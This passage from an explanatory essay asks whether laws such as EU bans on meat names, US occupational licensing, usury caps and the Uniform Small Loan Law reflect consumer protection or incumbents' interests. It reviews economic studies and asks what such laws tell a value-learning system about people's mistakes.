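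But this argument applies just as well to burgers and sausages, which the law left alone. The distinction is partly defensible, because "chicken" and "sirloin" refer to an animal or a part of one, while "burger" and "sausage" refer to a shape or a way of preparing food. "Steak" fits poorly in the first group, though, since people already use it for thick slices of fish. If some buyers overestimate the protein in plant-based food, a clearer protein figure on the front of the packet would correct the error for burgers as well as steaks.

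Some members of Parliament now want to remove the distinction. New proposals would add "burger", "hamburger", "nugget", "sausage", "meatball" and "rabbit" to the list, according to *Terms including 'burger' and 'sausage' could be added to EU naming ban* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026). They would also limit the protected names to products made exclusively from meat, apart from substances needed to manufacture them. Hybrid products, in which a company replaces part of the meat with vegetables, could not use the names even if the company printed the percentages on the front. The Parliament's agriculture committee was due to vote in December 2026.

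The rules may already cover food that nobody mistakes for meat. The European Snacks Association has warned that they could apply to roast chicken and smoky bacon crisps, Bambridge-Sutton reported in *EU’s ‘meaty names’ ban could include meat-flavoured crisps* (2026). Four members of the centre-right European People's Party have proposed exempting snacks, sauces, seasonings and condiments, arguing that people clearly understand that these differ from meat and meat substitutes. BEUC makes much the same point about vegan bacon, which, unlike crisps, competes with livestock farmers' products.

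Farmers would have had the same reason to seek the ban on meat names even if every shopper had understood every label. The ban was part of a law to strengthen farmers' position, which suggests that many legislators would still have supported it too. For a value learner, the ban is therefore weak evidence that people who buy vegan steak are making a mistake. The evidence would be stronger if the ban's supporters had shown that buyers often got something other than what they thought they had bought, as the chemists showed for lard and milk.

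## Occupational licensing: who obtained it and whether it helps customers

Food laws mostly govern what a seller may put in a packet or print on it, while occupational licensing governs who may sell. The stated reason for licensing is that customers cannot judge quality. A homeowner who needs a new roof cannot tell a careful roofer from a careless one, and she may not find out which she hired until a storm years later. On the public-interest theory, a licensing law helps her by keeping untrained roofers out. The rival explanation is that licensing raises incumbents' earnings by limiting who can enter their occupation, whether or not the newcomers are any good.

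A trade can seek a licensing law both to protect the public and to raise its own prices. In 1952 the Council of State Governments opened a report on licensing with a story about tradesmen who ask a governor to license their trade. The governor asks whether they want to protect the public or to create a monopoly and raise prices. Their spokesman says they are "interested in a little of each". Carollo and colleagues repeat the story, which they think may be apocryphal, and conclude from 150 years of data that his answer is about right.

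### Licensing, certification and registration

American states regulate occupations in three main ways. Registration requires workers to notify the state that they are practising, but sets no qualifications. Certification reserves a job title by law for certified people, but lets anyone do the work. Licensing bars anyone without the credential from doing the work.

Certification solves much of the problem of homeowners not knowing who is trained. If only trained people may call themselves certified roofers, a homeowner can find one, and a neighbour who would rather save money can still hire someone else. Licensing takes away the neighbour's option, so a legislator needs a further reason to justify it, such as that people would hire badly even if they knew who was trained, or that bad work injures third parties. A value learner that treats a licensing law as evidence that hiring an untrained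 roofer is a choice mistake assumes the first reason, which the legislature may never have considered.

Carollo and colleagues built their dataset from the texts of the laws that state legislatures passed between 1870 and 2020. It covers the 48 contiguous states and more than 250 occupations, which account for over 90 percent of regulated jobs. They estimate that licensed occupations made up about 5 or 6 percent of American employment in 1950 and more than 20 percent in 2020. Part of the increase came from growth in already licensed occupations, which would have raised the share to about 12 percent even if states had passed no new licensing laws after 1950.

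Certification and registration each covered less than 1 percent of employment even at their peak. States later replaced more than half of these laws with licensing. They almost never replaced licensing with certification or registration, and they permanently repealed fewer than 5 percent of the policies in the data. Many of the repeals came after the work had practically disappeared, as with horseshoeing and watchmaking.

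If legislators wanted the mildest rule that worked, they would presumably sometimes find that they had gone too far and return to certification. The one-way movement from certification to licensing fits better with incumbents who keep asking for more protection and never less. This evidence is not conclusive, because certification may have failed in some occupations, and legislators who relax a rule risk being blamed for the next accident.

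### Riskier work is licensed more often and earlier

If customers' ignorance had nothing to do with licensing, states would license safe and simple jobs about as often as dangerous and difficult ones. To test this, Carollo and colleagues scored occupations on three traits. One combines how serious a worker's errors can be with how often and how freely the worker makes decisions. The other two are the complexity of the tasks and the amount of direct contact with the public.

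The scores come from a US Department of Labor survey of what workers do. Licensing itself may lead people to rate a job as dangerous or difficult, so the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each score from only the written description of the job's tasks. They could then apply the same model to government dictionaries of occupations from 1939 and 1977.

They found that in 2020 an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on the seriousness of errors was about 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state. The figure was the same for complexity and 9 points for contact with the public. The main exceptions are barbers and cosmetologists, whom every state licenses even though they score below average on both seriousness and complexity.

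States also tended to regulate riskier occupations first. The earliest laws covered lawyers, pharmacists, physicians and others whose occupations rank near the top on all three scores. Between 1900 and 1950 states began regulating less risky work, including hairdressing and manicure. By the end of that period the newly regulated occupations were no riskier than the typical job and slightly less complex. The average scores rose again after 1950, partly because new kinds of work had appeared. Among occupations of the same age, states still tended to regulate the riskier ones first.

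The type of regulation also follows a sensible pattern. As of 2020, states tended to license work that was both risky and complex, certify work that was complex but not risky, and register work that was risky but not complex. One would expect this if legislatures used titles to inform customers and bans to prevent accidents, although the data contain only 92 certification laws for that year.

These results count against the view that the public interest is only a pretext. However, the scores measure how plausible the case for protection is, not how often customers chose badly, and legislators who did not care about customers could produce the same pattern.

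### How lobbying can produce both useful rules and excessive ones

Carollo and colleagues show how with their model of a politician who weighs contributions against welfare. A licence in the model is a compulsory period of training plus a fee. Ignoring the fee, an extra month of required training raises pay in the occupation by

(εg + σc) / (ε + σ)

Here g is how much more customers would pay for the better-trained worker, as a percentage of the price, and c is what the month costs the average worker, as a percentage of earnings. The term ε measures how readily customers switch to other services, and σ measures how readily workers switch to other occupations. Pay rises partly because customers value the training (g) and partly because its cost keeps some people out (c).

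Because the formula includes g, even a politician who cared only about contributions would be more likely to license surgeons than cashiers. Customers do not have to lobby for this to happen, and Carollo and colleagues note that organised consumers have rarely supported licensing bills.

The same formula explains why standards tend to require too much training. Suppose ε and σ are equal, so pay rises by the average of g and c. Suppose also that each month of training costs the average worker 2 percent of earnings. Customers value the first month highly and each later month less than the one before.

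| Month of required training | Extra that customers would pay | Rise in pay | Net gain to a member who must train | Net gain to a grandfathered member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Second | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Third | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| Fourth | 1% | 1.5% | −0.5% | 1.5% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1% | −1% | 1% |

For society, a month of training is worth requiring as long as customers value it at more than the 2 percent it costs. The first two months are worth more than that, and the third breaks even. Members who must do the training themselves would stop at the same point, because it costs them as much as it costs everyone else.

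However, most licensing statutes include grandfathering, which gives existing practitioners a licence automatically or lets them substitute years of experience for training. A fully exempt member does none of the five months of training and so gains from every month required. Even the fifth month, which customers consider worthless, raises pay by 1 percent because it discourages newcomers. A politician who gives any weight to the association's contributions will therefore choose a longer requirement than is best for society.

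Members may also be more able or better educated than the average worker, which would make training cost them less and again lead to standards that are too high. If training cost them more, the model would predict standards that were too low.

This suggests that a value learner should give more weight to whether a licence exists than to how strict it is. A state's decision to license an occupation is some evidence that customers value training in it, but the number of hours required depends heavily on how much of the cost the people who asked for the rule avoided. Even the decision to license is imperfect evidence, because the table shows that exempt members gain a little from a training requirement when nobody values the training.

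### When the laws passed and who pushed for them

A licensing board has costs that hardly depend on how many people it oversees. If fees must cover them, 10,000 plumbers can support a board much more easily than 100 can. Consistent with this, Carollo and colleagues estimate that between 1870 and 1940, doubling the number of practitioners in a state raised the yearly chance that the state would regulate them by about a third, from a base of just under 2 percent.

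In later decades the number of practitioners matters less, although the data on it are also worse, and party politics matters more. From 1980 to 2020 the yearly chance of regulation was about 1 percent. It was 0.18 percentage points higher when Democrats controlled the whole state government and 0.27 points lower when Republicans did. The federal government also effectively required states to license several occupations in this period, including commercial drivers, nursing assistants and mortgage loan originators. Lobbying by the occupations themselves probably played a smaller part in these federally required laws than in the early licensing laws. States also tended to regulate an occupation once their neighbours had.

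None of this evidence separates the incumbents' interests from the customers'. Two other tests come closer to doing so, one based on immigration and the other on when professional associations were founded.

Incumbents have more reason to want licensing when newcomers are arriving, and during the mass migration from Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many newcomers were immigrants. Comparing states with many and few immigrant barbers would be misleading, because immigrants may have avoided states that were about to license barbers or gone to states where business was good. Carollo and colleagues therefore used a shift-share instrument, which predicts arrivals from facts largely unrelated to a state's market for barbers.

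Suppose 50,000 people came from Italy in the past five years, 4 percent of earlier Italian migrants live in Ohio, and 3 percent of Italian migrants in the other states work as barbers. The prediction is then 50,000 × 0.04 × 0.03 = 60 new Italian barbers in Ohio. The researchers made this calculation for every country of origin, added up the results and divided by the number of native-born barbers in the state. They left Ohio out when calculating the share of migrants working as barbers so that local conditions in Ohio's barber trade would not affect the prediction.

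The researchers then compared the same occupation across states in the same year. One more predicted immigrant per native worker over five years raised the chance of regulation by about 11 percentage points and the chance of licensing by about 13. An inflow that large would double an all-native workforce, so ordinary inflows had much smaller effects. When they counted arrivals over ten years, the estimates fell to about 2 and 3 points.

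Before a state regulated an occupation, predicted arrivals closely matched actual growth in the number of immigrant workers, but the match was weaker afterwards, which suggests that the laws shielded natives from competition. Part of the explanation may be that customers found foreign training hard to judge and so had more need of a licence where immigrants were numerous. But an exam would have met that need, and many of the statutes also required American citizenship, which does not affect a person's ability to keep accounts. A historian quoted by Carollo and colleagues writes that citizenship rules were important in protecting the young American accounting profession from "overwhelming competition" from Britain, and that they played a part in the politics behind Wisconsin's 1913 accountancy law.

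The other test uses the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations: accountants, architects, civil engineers, dentists, lawyers, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and real estate brokers. Each profession organised at different times in different states, so the researchers could compare states that had just gained an association with states that still had none. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation rose by over 20 percentage points, then levelled off. The founding of a national association had no such effect.

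Before the associations appeared, these states had not been moving towards regulation any faster than others, so it is less likely that something else, such as a growing profession, caused both the association and the law. But practitioners may have founded associations because they had already decided to seek a law. The Maryland nurses' association, founded in 1903, reported three years later that state registration had been "the principal feature" of the early work of all such nursing societies, and that 12 of the 21 had obtained it. If so, the 20 points measure the effect of an organised campaign more than the effect of having an association, though this hardly matters for judging who obtained the laws.

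The national society of civil engineers at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states, and the founding of civil engineering associations had no effect on regulation. An association's effect seems to have depended on what its members wanted.

### Stigler's test and the case for customers' ignorance

Practitioners may still have asked for these laws to get rid of quacks. Stigler's 1971 article, which tested capture theory on truck weight limits, also included a test on licensing that shows how hard it is to tell the two motives apart.

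Stigler expected an occupation to win a licence earlier in states where it had more members relative to the labour force and where more of them worked in large cities, since people who live close together are easier to organise. He tested this for a number of occupations using the year each state first regulated entry. More than half of his estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion, but all nine of the statistically significant ones were in the direction he expected. He also compared licensed and unlicensed professions in 1960. Members of the licensed professions earned more and were less likely to work for businesses, which have the motive and the means to oppose a law that raises their wage bill.

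Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, argued that most evidence that practitioners sought licensing to limit competition fits equally well with the theory that licensing protects customers who cannot judge the quality of the work. Under either theory, practitioners campaign for the law, fewer people enter the occupation and earnings rise. Earnings could rise because competition has fallen, or because customers will pay more for work they can rely on.

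Law and Kim studied 11 occupations between 1880 and 1930 and, like Stigler, found a link between cities and licensing. More urban states were quicker to license architects, lawyers, physicians and veterinarians. But they argued that this was because people in a small town knew which doctors to avoid, while people in a growing city bought from strangers whose reputations they didn't know. Stigler had treated a concentration of practitioners in cities as a sign that they could organise, while Law and Kim treated a state's urban population as a sign that its customers were ill informed. The two measures differ somewhat, but neither can rule out the other explanation.

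The newer data weaken both arguments. Carollo and colleagues found that before 1940, more urban states were slightly slower to regulate than less urban states with similar populations and numbers of practitioners. Earlier results may have reflected the size of the market, since a larger market makes a licensing board affordable whatever its purpose.

Law and Kim's other evidence does not depend on cities. They found that licensing slowed the growth of only four of the 11 occupations: architects, dentists, physicians and veterinarians. They pointed out that customers hire dentists, physicians and veterinarians directly and can suffer badly from poor work, whereas a bad haircut does little harm and engineers are hired mostly by firms. Law and Kim acknowledged that architects do not fit this explanation. The pattern could also mean that doctors and dentists were better than barbers at getting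 strict rules passed and enforced.

Their best evidence comes from comparing states' death rates with how many of seven medical licensing requirements each state had in 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930, allowing for income, urbanisation, the supply of doctors and lasting differences between states. As states tightened their rules, infant deaths, maternal deaths and deaths from appendicitis fell, but overall deaths and cancer deaths did not. This is roughly what one would expect if licensing produced better doctors, because a doctor of the time could operate on an appendix or manage a difficult birth but could do little about cancer. If a state were merely becoming healthier, overall deaths would probably have fallen too. Stricter rules made no clear difference to deaths from diabetes, which is puzzling because insulin became available in 1922.

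Requiring four years of medical school and two years of college beforehand reduced the number of doctors the most, and these requirements were also the most likely to have improved doctors' skill. Law and Kim found no sign that stricter licensing raised doctors' incomes, but this evidence is limited because their income data cover only 1929 to 1932, when the Depression was disrupting everyone's earnings and states still differed on only three of the seven requirements.

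Law and Kim concluded that customers' ignorance explains the evidence from this period better than capture does. This conclusion is reasonable for medicine but does not extend easily to the many later laws for less dangerous work. Even in medicine, the finding concerns the laws' effects rather than their sponsors' motives.

### Prices and satisfaction on a home-services platform

The most detailed evidence on how modern licensing affects customers comes from an American website where people request home repairs and professionals send quotes. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues analysed more than a million of these requests in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020).

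Professionals on the site can upload proof of a licence, and the company checks it before showing customers a badge. The check usually takes several days, and its length does not depend on who the professional is. The researchers could therefore compare a professional's success in the days just before and just after the badge appeared, and they found no detectable difference. By contrast, a professional's first review raised a bid's chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points, on a site where about 7 percent of bids led to a recorded hire.

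In a separate survey of over 5,000 people who had recently hired someone for home repairs, fewer than 1 percent listed licensing among their top three reasons for choosing that person. About 37 percent did not know whether the law required a licence for the job. People may still value licences. Of those surveyed, 53 percent favoured licensing and 16 percent opposed it, and many may ignore badges because they assume that the state has already kept out incompetent workers. Farronato and colleagues add some evidence in their 2024 published version that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes, so a licence may matter more for a professional who has few reviews.

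To study the laws themselves, the researchers scored the strictness of each state's rules for each occupation, using fees, exams, education, experience and minimum age. Oregon's rules for pest controllers are close to the average. Applicants must be at least 18, pay $206 and pass two exams. Rhode Island's rules for plumbers are about one standard deviation stricter. Applicants must be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years' experience.

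A one-standard-deviation increase in the strictness of licensing rules was associated with 2.2 percent fewer quotes and 3.2 percent higher prices for completed sales. For jobs that the researchers predicted would cost over $1,000, prices were more than 20 percent higher. Customers under stricter rules were no more likely to give five stars or to use the site again. The comparison leaves out states that did not regulate the occupation, so it shows the effect of making a licence harder to get, which may differ from the effect of requiring one at all.

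Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that ratings can measure only some things. Customers write reviews soon after the job, when a roof that will leak in three years looks the same as one that won't. They will not mention danger to the neighbours, and some failures are too rare to affect an average rating noticeably.

Stricter rules can be worth having even if they have no visible effect on customer reviews, because they may prevent rare but costly accidents. Suppose they cut the share of jobs that cause a serious fire or collapse from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, and that each such accident costs $100,000. The benefit would be $10 a job. The average price of a completed sale in the data was $239, so a 3.2 percent increase would be about $8, less than the benefit. But among the roughly 122,500 hires that the researchers used to measure satisfaction, the rules would have prevented only about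 12 accidents, far too few to noticeably change the share of five-star reviews, even if every victim wrote a review.

The example shows that customers' ratings are good evidence about tidiness, punctuality and visible workmanship but poor evidence about safety, the reason legislators most often cite for licensing. It does not show that strict rules prevent accidents. To study safety, researchers need records of fires, injuries, insurance claims or deaths.

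### What licensing costs workers and customers overall

Kleiner and Soltas (2019), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to estimate the total gain or loss from licensing without measuring quality directly. They used differences in which occupations each state licenses, such as dental assistants, who are licensed in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin.

Kleiner and Soltas use employment to judge whether compulsory training is worth its cost. The training reduces the number of workers by discouraging people from entering the occupation. But if customers value the training at more than it costs, they will buy more of the service, which can attract enough workers to offset the loss. A large fall in employment therefore suggests that the training is not worth its cost. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises hourly wages by 15 percent and reduces employment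 by 29 percent.

Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing an occupation reduces its surplus, the total value that workers and customers get from trading its services, by about 12 percent. Customers bear about 30 percent of this loss, because the improvement in quality is worth only about 80 percent of the price increase to them. Workers bear the other 70 percent, because higher wages make up for only about 60 percent of what the training costs them.

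Grandfathering explains why workers' associations campaign for licensing laws that make workers worse off. Existing practitioners get the higher wages without the training, and the loss falls on people who enter later, most of whom do not yet belong to any association when the law passes.

These estimates cover only occupations that some states license and others do not, so they exclude physicians, whom every state licenses. According to Carollo and colleagues, a later version of the study found that licensing does better in occupations that many states license. They also report that their own three scores for seriousness, complexity and public contact explain about 30 percent of the differences in how much customers value licensing.

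Kleiner and Soltas also had to assume that the amount customers will pay for training measures its worth. They allowed for customers who cannot tell which workers are trained, but not for customers who underestimate how dangerous an untrained worker is, or for harm to passers-by. They noted that either this underestimation or this harm could justify a licence. A value learner cannot use their result to decide whether hiring an unlicensed worker is a choice mistake, because their method assumes that customers judge the value of training correctly.

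### Midwives and the doctors who wanted them gone

Most studies of stricter licensing have found no improvement in quality, and some have found a decline. Farronato and colleagues list such results for electricians, building contractors, dentists, accountants and other occupations. The clearest evidence of an improvement comes from the early twentieth century, when many American women gave birth at home, attended by a single doctor or midwife. If the mother died, it was often because of what that person had done.

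Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared maternal deaths across states as 22 of them began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced these deaths by 7 to 8 percent. At the time, about 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births, so licensing saved roughly 50 of them. Infant deaths may also have fallen slightly.

Hygiene might have been improving in the same states at the same time, independently of the laws. The researchers tested for this by looking at deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth. Better hygiene should have reduced these deaths too, but they did not fall when states licensed midwives. This makes the study much stronger evidence of a benefit to customers than any satisfaction survey.

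The campaign for these laws was partly self-interested, since doctors competed with midwives for patients. Public health officials and doctors blamed midwives for childbed fever, an infection that caused about half of all deaths in childbirth, and several prominent doctors wanted to abolish midwifery. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political influence to defend themselves. But studies from the time found that mothers were more likely to die under a doctor's care than under a trained midwife's, partly because doctors used forceps too freely and carried infections from their other patients.

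The midwifery laws deserved some weight even though a rival profession had pressed for them, because some untrained midwives were causing mothers' deaths. But the laws also implied that midwives in general were the problem and doctors the solution, which was wrong. Switching from a trained midwife to a doctor may have been a more serious mistake than using an untrained midwife, and the campaign against midwives encouraged mothers to switch.

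These laws would be expected to bring larger benefits than most modern ones, because they introduced training and basic hygiene into an unregulated market where the harm was common and deadly. A modern state that adds 200 hours to an existing requirement changes much less. Today's midwifery laws can even give mothers more choice of provider. Kiser (2024) found that when states began to license midwives who are not nurses, home births rose by 20 to 30 percent, with little sign of any effect on the health of mothers or babies.

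### How licensing boards treat their own members

Licensing boards set entry rules, but they can also punish licensed people who turn out to be dangerous or dishonest, and take away their right to work. How boards use this power is a good test of what licensing is for. Strict entry rules may benefit both customers and incumbents, while strict discipline protects customers but works against incumbents. If boards mainly served customers, one would expect them to treat a practitioner who has injured someone at least as harshly as an applicant who is short of training hours.

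In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), the legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth describes licensing boards that shield insiders from competition with unnecessary barriers to work and then overlook unethical behaviour by people who already have a licence. Her research included nearly 200 interviews and many hours at board meetings, and covered jobs from hairdressing to medicine and law.

The United States has more than 1,500 licensing boards, and most of their members are volunteers from the occupation they regulate. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* calls this a "grand bargain", in which a profession polices itself in return for freedom from outside interference. A dentist on a dental board may know a colleague accused of misconduct and can easily imagine being in the same position, but she has much less reason to sympathise with an applicant from another state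 who would compete with her.

Self-interest is only part of the explanation. Allensworth also found boards that wanted to discipline bad practitioners but lacked the resources to investigate them. Interviews and observation are good for showing how board members reason and what their boards can't afford to do. They are less useful for estimating how many dangerous practitioners keep their licences, which would require counting complaints and outcomes across many boards.

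## Interest-rate caps and small-loan laws: borrowers, incumbents and licensed lenders

Usury laws cap the interest lenders may charge, and legislators have long defended them as protection for people who borrow out of need. Massachusetts had a cap of 8 percent in 1641. In the eighteenth century its cap was 6 percent, and a lender who exceeded it could lose both the interest and the principal (Rockoff 2003, *Prodigals and Projectors*).

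An interest-rate cap helps borrowers only if someone will still lend at or below it. Established businesses in the nineteenth century had a possible reason to want low caps, which could leave newer rivals without credit. In the early twentieth century, a charity campaigned to let lenders charge 42 percent a year so that poor people could still get loans.

### How a cap can protect established firms

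Suppose lenders can earn 5 percent a year on safe loans and the law caps interest at 8 percent. An established mill owner with land to pledge as security can borrow at 5 or 6 percent. A newcomer who wants to build a competing mill has no land and a 1 in 10 chance of failing and repaying nothing. To earn 5 percent on average, a lender must charge him about 17 percent, since 0.9 × 1.167 = 1.05. At 8 percent the lender would lose about 3 percent on average, so nobody lends to him. The established owner can still borrow and has one fewer rival. He may even borrow at a lower rate, because lenders must find other borrowers for the money they would have lent to newcomers.

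In *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, Benmelech and Moskowitz (2010) proposed this mechanism to explain American usury laws. They collected data on the caps and penalties in 33 states from 1787 to 1891. Seventeen of these states abolished their caps at some point.

The mechanism works only if the caps restricted lending. Lenders could sometimes evade them, for example by disguising interest as a penalty for late payment. But Benmelech and Moskowitz found that after a state raised its cap, its national banks lent more per resident the following year. A cap one percentage point higher was associated with about 5.7 percent more growth in the state's output per head over the next decade. The number of farms under 10 acres grew about 6 points faster after such an increase, while the number over 1,000 acres grew about 13 points more slowly.

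They were cautious about the growth figures, because whatever led a state to loosen its usury law may also have helped its economy in other ways. The farm figures are more informative, since a general boom would probably have helped farms of every size. But usury laws also loosened after the Civil War, when many southern plantations were breaking up into small tenant farms, and that breakup may account for part of the pattern.

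### Evidence on who wanted low caps

Because capture theory and public-interest theory both imply that caps affect lending, Benmelech and Moskowitz looked for circumstances in which their predictions differ. Under capture theory, incumbents obtained the caps, so caps should have been lowest where incumbents had the most political power and where other laws also kept newcomers out. Under public-interest theory, legislators wanted to protect borrowers from powerful lenders, so caps should have been lowest where few banks competed, where the state also helped poor debtors, and where the public was paying attention.

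| Circumstance | Prediction if incumbents obtained the caps | Prediction if legislators were protecting borrowers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only men who owned land or paid taxes could vote | Lower caps | No particular link | Caps 1.3 points lower |
| The state limited both voting and the formation of companies | Lower caps | No particular link | Caps about 1.5 points lower |
| The state gave relief to debtors | No particular link | Lower caps | No clear link |
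| A few banks held most of the banking capital | No particular link | Lower caps | No clear link |
| Newspapers sold more copies per resident | Higher caps | Lower caps | Higher caps |

The average cap was about 7.6 percent, so a difference of 1.3 points is large. Benmelech and Moskowitz estimated it by comparing each state's caps before and after the state changed its voting rules, allowing for nationwide changes in the same years. The estimate depends partly on how they treated states with no cap, which they assigned a rate five points above the highest cap anywhere that year. They report similar results with other methods.

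In the early nineteenth century, founders of a company usually needed a special act of the legislature. States later passed general incorporation laws, which let people form companies without one. States that restricted voting by wealth were 22 percentage points more likely to lack such a law. This link is harder to explain as an effort to help borrowers, because making it hard to start a company protects existing companies and does not help people who need loans.

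Bankers do not seem to have been the incumbents behind lower interest-rate caps. Manufacturers and large farmers would have wanted limits on voting and on new companies, but free entry into banking, so that banks would compete to lend to them. States with that combination of laws had caps 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points lower. In states whose laws suited bankers instead, caps were no lower than elsewhere.

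Financial panics provide another test. If a panic raises the safe interest rate from 5 to 9 percent, an 8 percent cap prevents both established mill owners and newcomers from borrowing. States raised their caps by roughly one percentage point during and just after the panics of 1819, 1837, 1857, 1873 and 1884. They did not loosen their limits on new companies, which did not hurt incumbents in a panic.

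Raising a cap in a panic does not show that a legislature had selfish motives, because one that cared only about borrowers would also want to lift a cap that had stopped most lending. Benmelech and Moskowitz accept that both theories predict this. Later changes to the caps are better evidence of motive. Five years after a panic, the states that restricted voting by wealth had tended to lower their caps again, while the others had not.

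Benmelech and Moskowitz illustrate their argument with the panic of 1819, which the historian Murray Rothbard called America's first great economic crisis. By 1820 about a tenth of New York City's people were reportedly receiving poor relief. Many states passed stay laws, which postponed the seizure of debtors' property, and some barred creditors from selling it below a minimum price. No state tightened its usury laws, though this would have been an obvious time to do so if legislators had thought those laws helped debtors. Five of the nine frontier states that were passing stay laws had loosened their usury laws by 1820. Some industrialists, who also wanted tariffs on foreign goods, proposed restricting credit to limit competition. The *New York Daily Advertiser* pointed out that abolishing credit would help large capitalists at the expense of "young and enterprising merchants".

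This is the study's most direct evidence of businesses asking for less credit. The rest of the evidence shows which laws tended to occur together, and Benmelech and Moskowitz acknowledge that motives are hard to measure. They offer "a more benign interpretation", in which legislators meant to help weak borrowers but accidentally hurt them. That would explain why small farms did badly under low caps. It less easily explains why caps were lower where poor men could not vote, though property owners may have sincerely believed that poor men borrowed recklessly.

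Whatever the property owners believed, states tended to set higher interest-rate caps when more of the men the caps were supposed to protect could vote. Those men apparently preferred expensive credit to none. They may have been wrong about their own loans, but a value learner should be slow to infer this from the caps, since these men's votes seem to have loosened them.

### Usury laws as a form of insurance

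A cap can help borrowers even when no one has made a mistake. In *Neither a Borrower nor a Lender Be*, Glaeser and Scheinkman (1994) explained usury laws as a primitive kind of social insurance. In their model, people borrow when their income temporarily falls, and they have no other way to insure against this.

Suppose two farmers each have an occasional bad harvest, never in the same year, and whoever has the bad harvest borrows $100 from the other. The interest is $20 without a cap and $8 with an 8 percent cap. Over the years, each farmer gains $12 from the cap about as often as he loses $12. But as long as the lender is still willing to lend at 8 percent, both farmers are better off with the cap, because each gains the $12 when he is short of food and loses it when he has plenty.

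Glaeser and Scheinkman's model predicts lower caps where economic growth is slow and where inequality is high but temporary, since more people can then expect to both borrow and lend. They found a connection between inequality and usury laws in data from American states. They also thought that usury laws had at times served other purposes, such as keeping people from taking on too much debt, attacking commerce in general, and seeking rents.

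Benmelech and Moskowitz tested the insurance explanation against the nineteenth-century laws and found no support for it. Caps had no clear relation to debt relief, as the table shows, and bad farming years did not explain them either. The connection between caps and inequality could also reflect the interests of wealthy incumbents, who have more to protect and more influence where wealth is concentrated. Glaeser and Scheinkman had also considered a form of rent-seeking in which rich people are mainly lenders and use their power to keep caps high, but the link between low caps and voting limits counts against it.

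The insurance explanation is much more favorable to legislators than capture theory, but it gives a value learner no more reason to think borrowers were making mistakes.

### The Uniform Small Loan Law

Most of this evidence is about farms and businesses, which borrow to earn money. By 1900, many city workers were borrowing to get through an illness or a spell without work. Usury laws in most states capped interest at 6 to 8 percent, but lenders evaded the caps by adding fees and commissions, or by claiming to buy a worker's future wages rather than lend against them. Some lenders charged 400 percent a year or more on loans of $10 to $300. States rarely enforced their caps, leaving borrowers to sue.

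The Russell Sage Foundation, a New York charity that a financier's widow set up in 1907 with $10 million, took on the problems of small-loan lending. It hired Arthur Ham, who had studied the trade as a graduate student at Columbia University. Ham first promoted charitable loan societies, hoping their competition would force commercial lenders to behave better. After a few years he decided this would not work, and by 1913 he had concluded that honest lenders would enter the business only if the law let them charge more.

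Carruthers, Guinnane and Lee, in *Bringing “Honest Capital” to Poor Borrowers*, traced the law that resulted. The Uniform Small Loan Law was a model bill for state legislatures. It covered loans of up to $300, at a time when the average worker outside farming earned about $1,400 a year, and it let licensed lenders charge up to 3.5 percent a month, or 42 percent a year. In return, the lenders had to accept several conditions:

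- They could charge interest only, with no fees of any kind.
- They had to post a bond and open their records to a state official.
- They had to give each borrower a written statement of the loan and the relevant parts of the law.
- If they took a claim on a borrower's wages, they had to notify the employer and the borrower's spouse.

Supporters of the high rate argued that a small loan costs almost as much to make as a large one. Suppose a worker borrows $50 and repays it in 12 equal monthly instalments, with interest on whatever is still owing. At 8 percent a year the lender receives $2.17 in interest, which has to cover checking the worker's references, collecting 12 payments and the losses on other borrowers who default. At 3.5 percent a month the lender receives $11.38. The Foundation's staff believed that no honest business could survive on $2.17, and that the usury laws had therefore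 left poor people with only dishonest lenders.

They also believed that much of the harm came from lenders hiding what a loan cost. Lenders had many ways to do this, and the ban on fees let borrowers compare them by a single number. The Foundation valued this so highly that until 1934 it opposed letting lenders charge a higher rate on the smallest loans, even though its staff knew that these loans cost more per dollar to make.

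### The Foundation's alliance with the lenders

In 1914 a group of small lenders formed a trade association, later named the American Association of Personal Finance Companies. Its members wanted a higher legal rate and a better reputation. In 1916 Ham met them to agree on a bill. He wanted a flat 3 percent a month, and they wanted 3 percent plus fees, which one member said would bring "a little higher return". After three days of debate they settled on 3.5 percent without fees. On a $100 loan repaid over a year, the extra half point raised the interest from $19.50 to $22.75.

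Anderson, Carruthers and Guinnane (2014), in *An Unlikely Alliance*, found that the Foundation nevertheless told the public that the rate was "scientific" and the product of "thorough study". The Foundation did its research on lending costs later. Rolf Nugent, who took charge of its credit work in 1934, concluded from that research that a lower rate would drive legitimate lenders out of business. He also studied states that had cut the rate, where the number of licensed lenders and the amount they lent fell sharply. These declines support his claim about costs but do not show whether the people who could no longer borrow were worse off.

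The lenders had several reasons to want the law. It made their contracts enforceable in court and their business respectable. It also threatened their less efficient competitors, many of whom could not survive under any cap. Two of the Foundation's researchers observed in 1935 that licensed lending had proved more profitable than expected. Profit rates had fallen, but so had costs and losses, and the loan offices were attracting better borrowers.

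The alliance looks like a case of Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, and critics at the time saw it that way. Fiorello LaGuardia, then a congressman from New York, called the bill an "inhuman, unconscionable, thieving proposition" and accused the Foundation of using research as a cover for usury. Kentucky's labour federation claimed that the Foundation was really a lenders' organisation.

Anderson and her co-authors argue that the Foundation controlled the lenders. The 1916 agreement required each side to consult the other before introducing the bill in a state. The Foundation often ignored this requirement, but rebuked the lenders when some of them did the same in Virginia in 1918. A new agreement in 1919 gave the Foundation the sole right to decide when to campaign in any state. The lenders accepted this because the public would have taken them for loan sharks if they had lacked the Foundation's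 approval. One of them wrote in 1924 that there was "no question" they would fail without its help.

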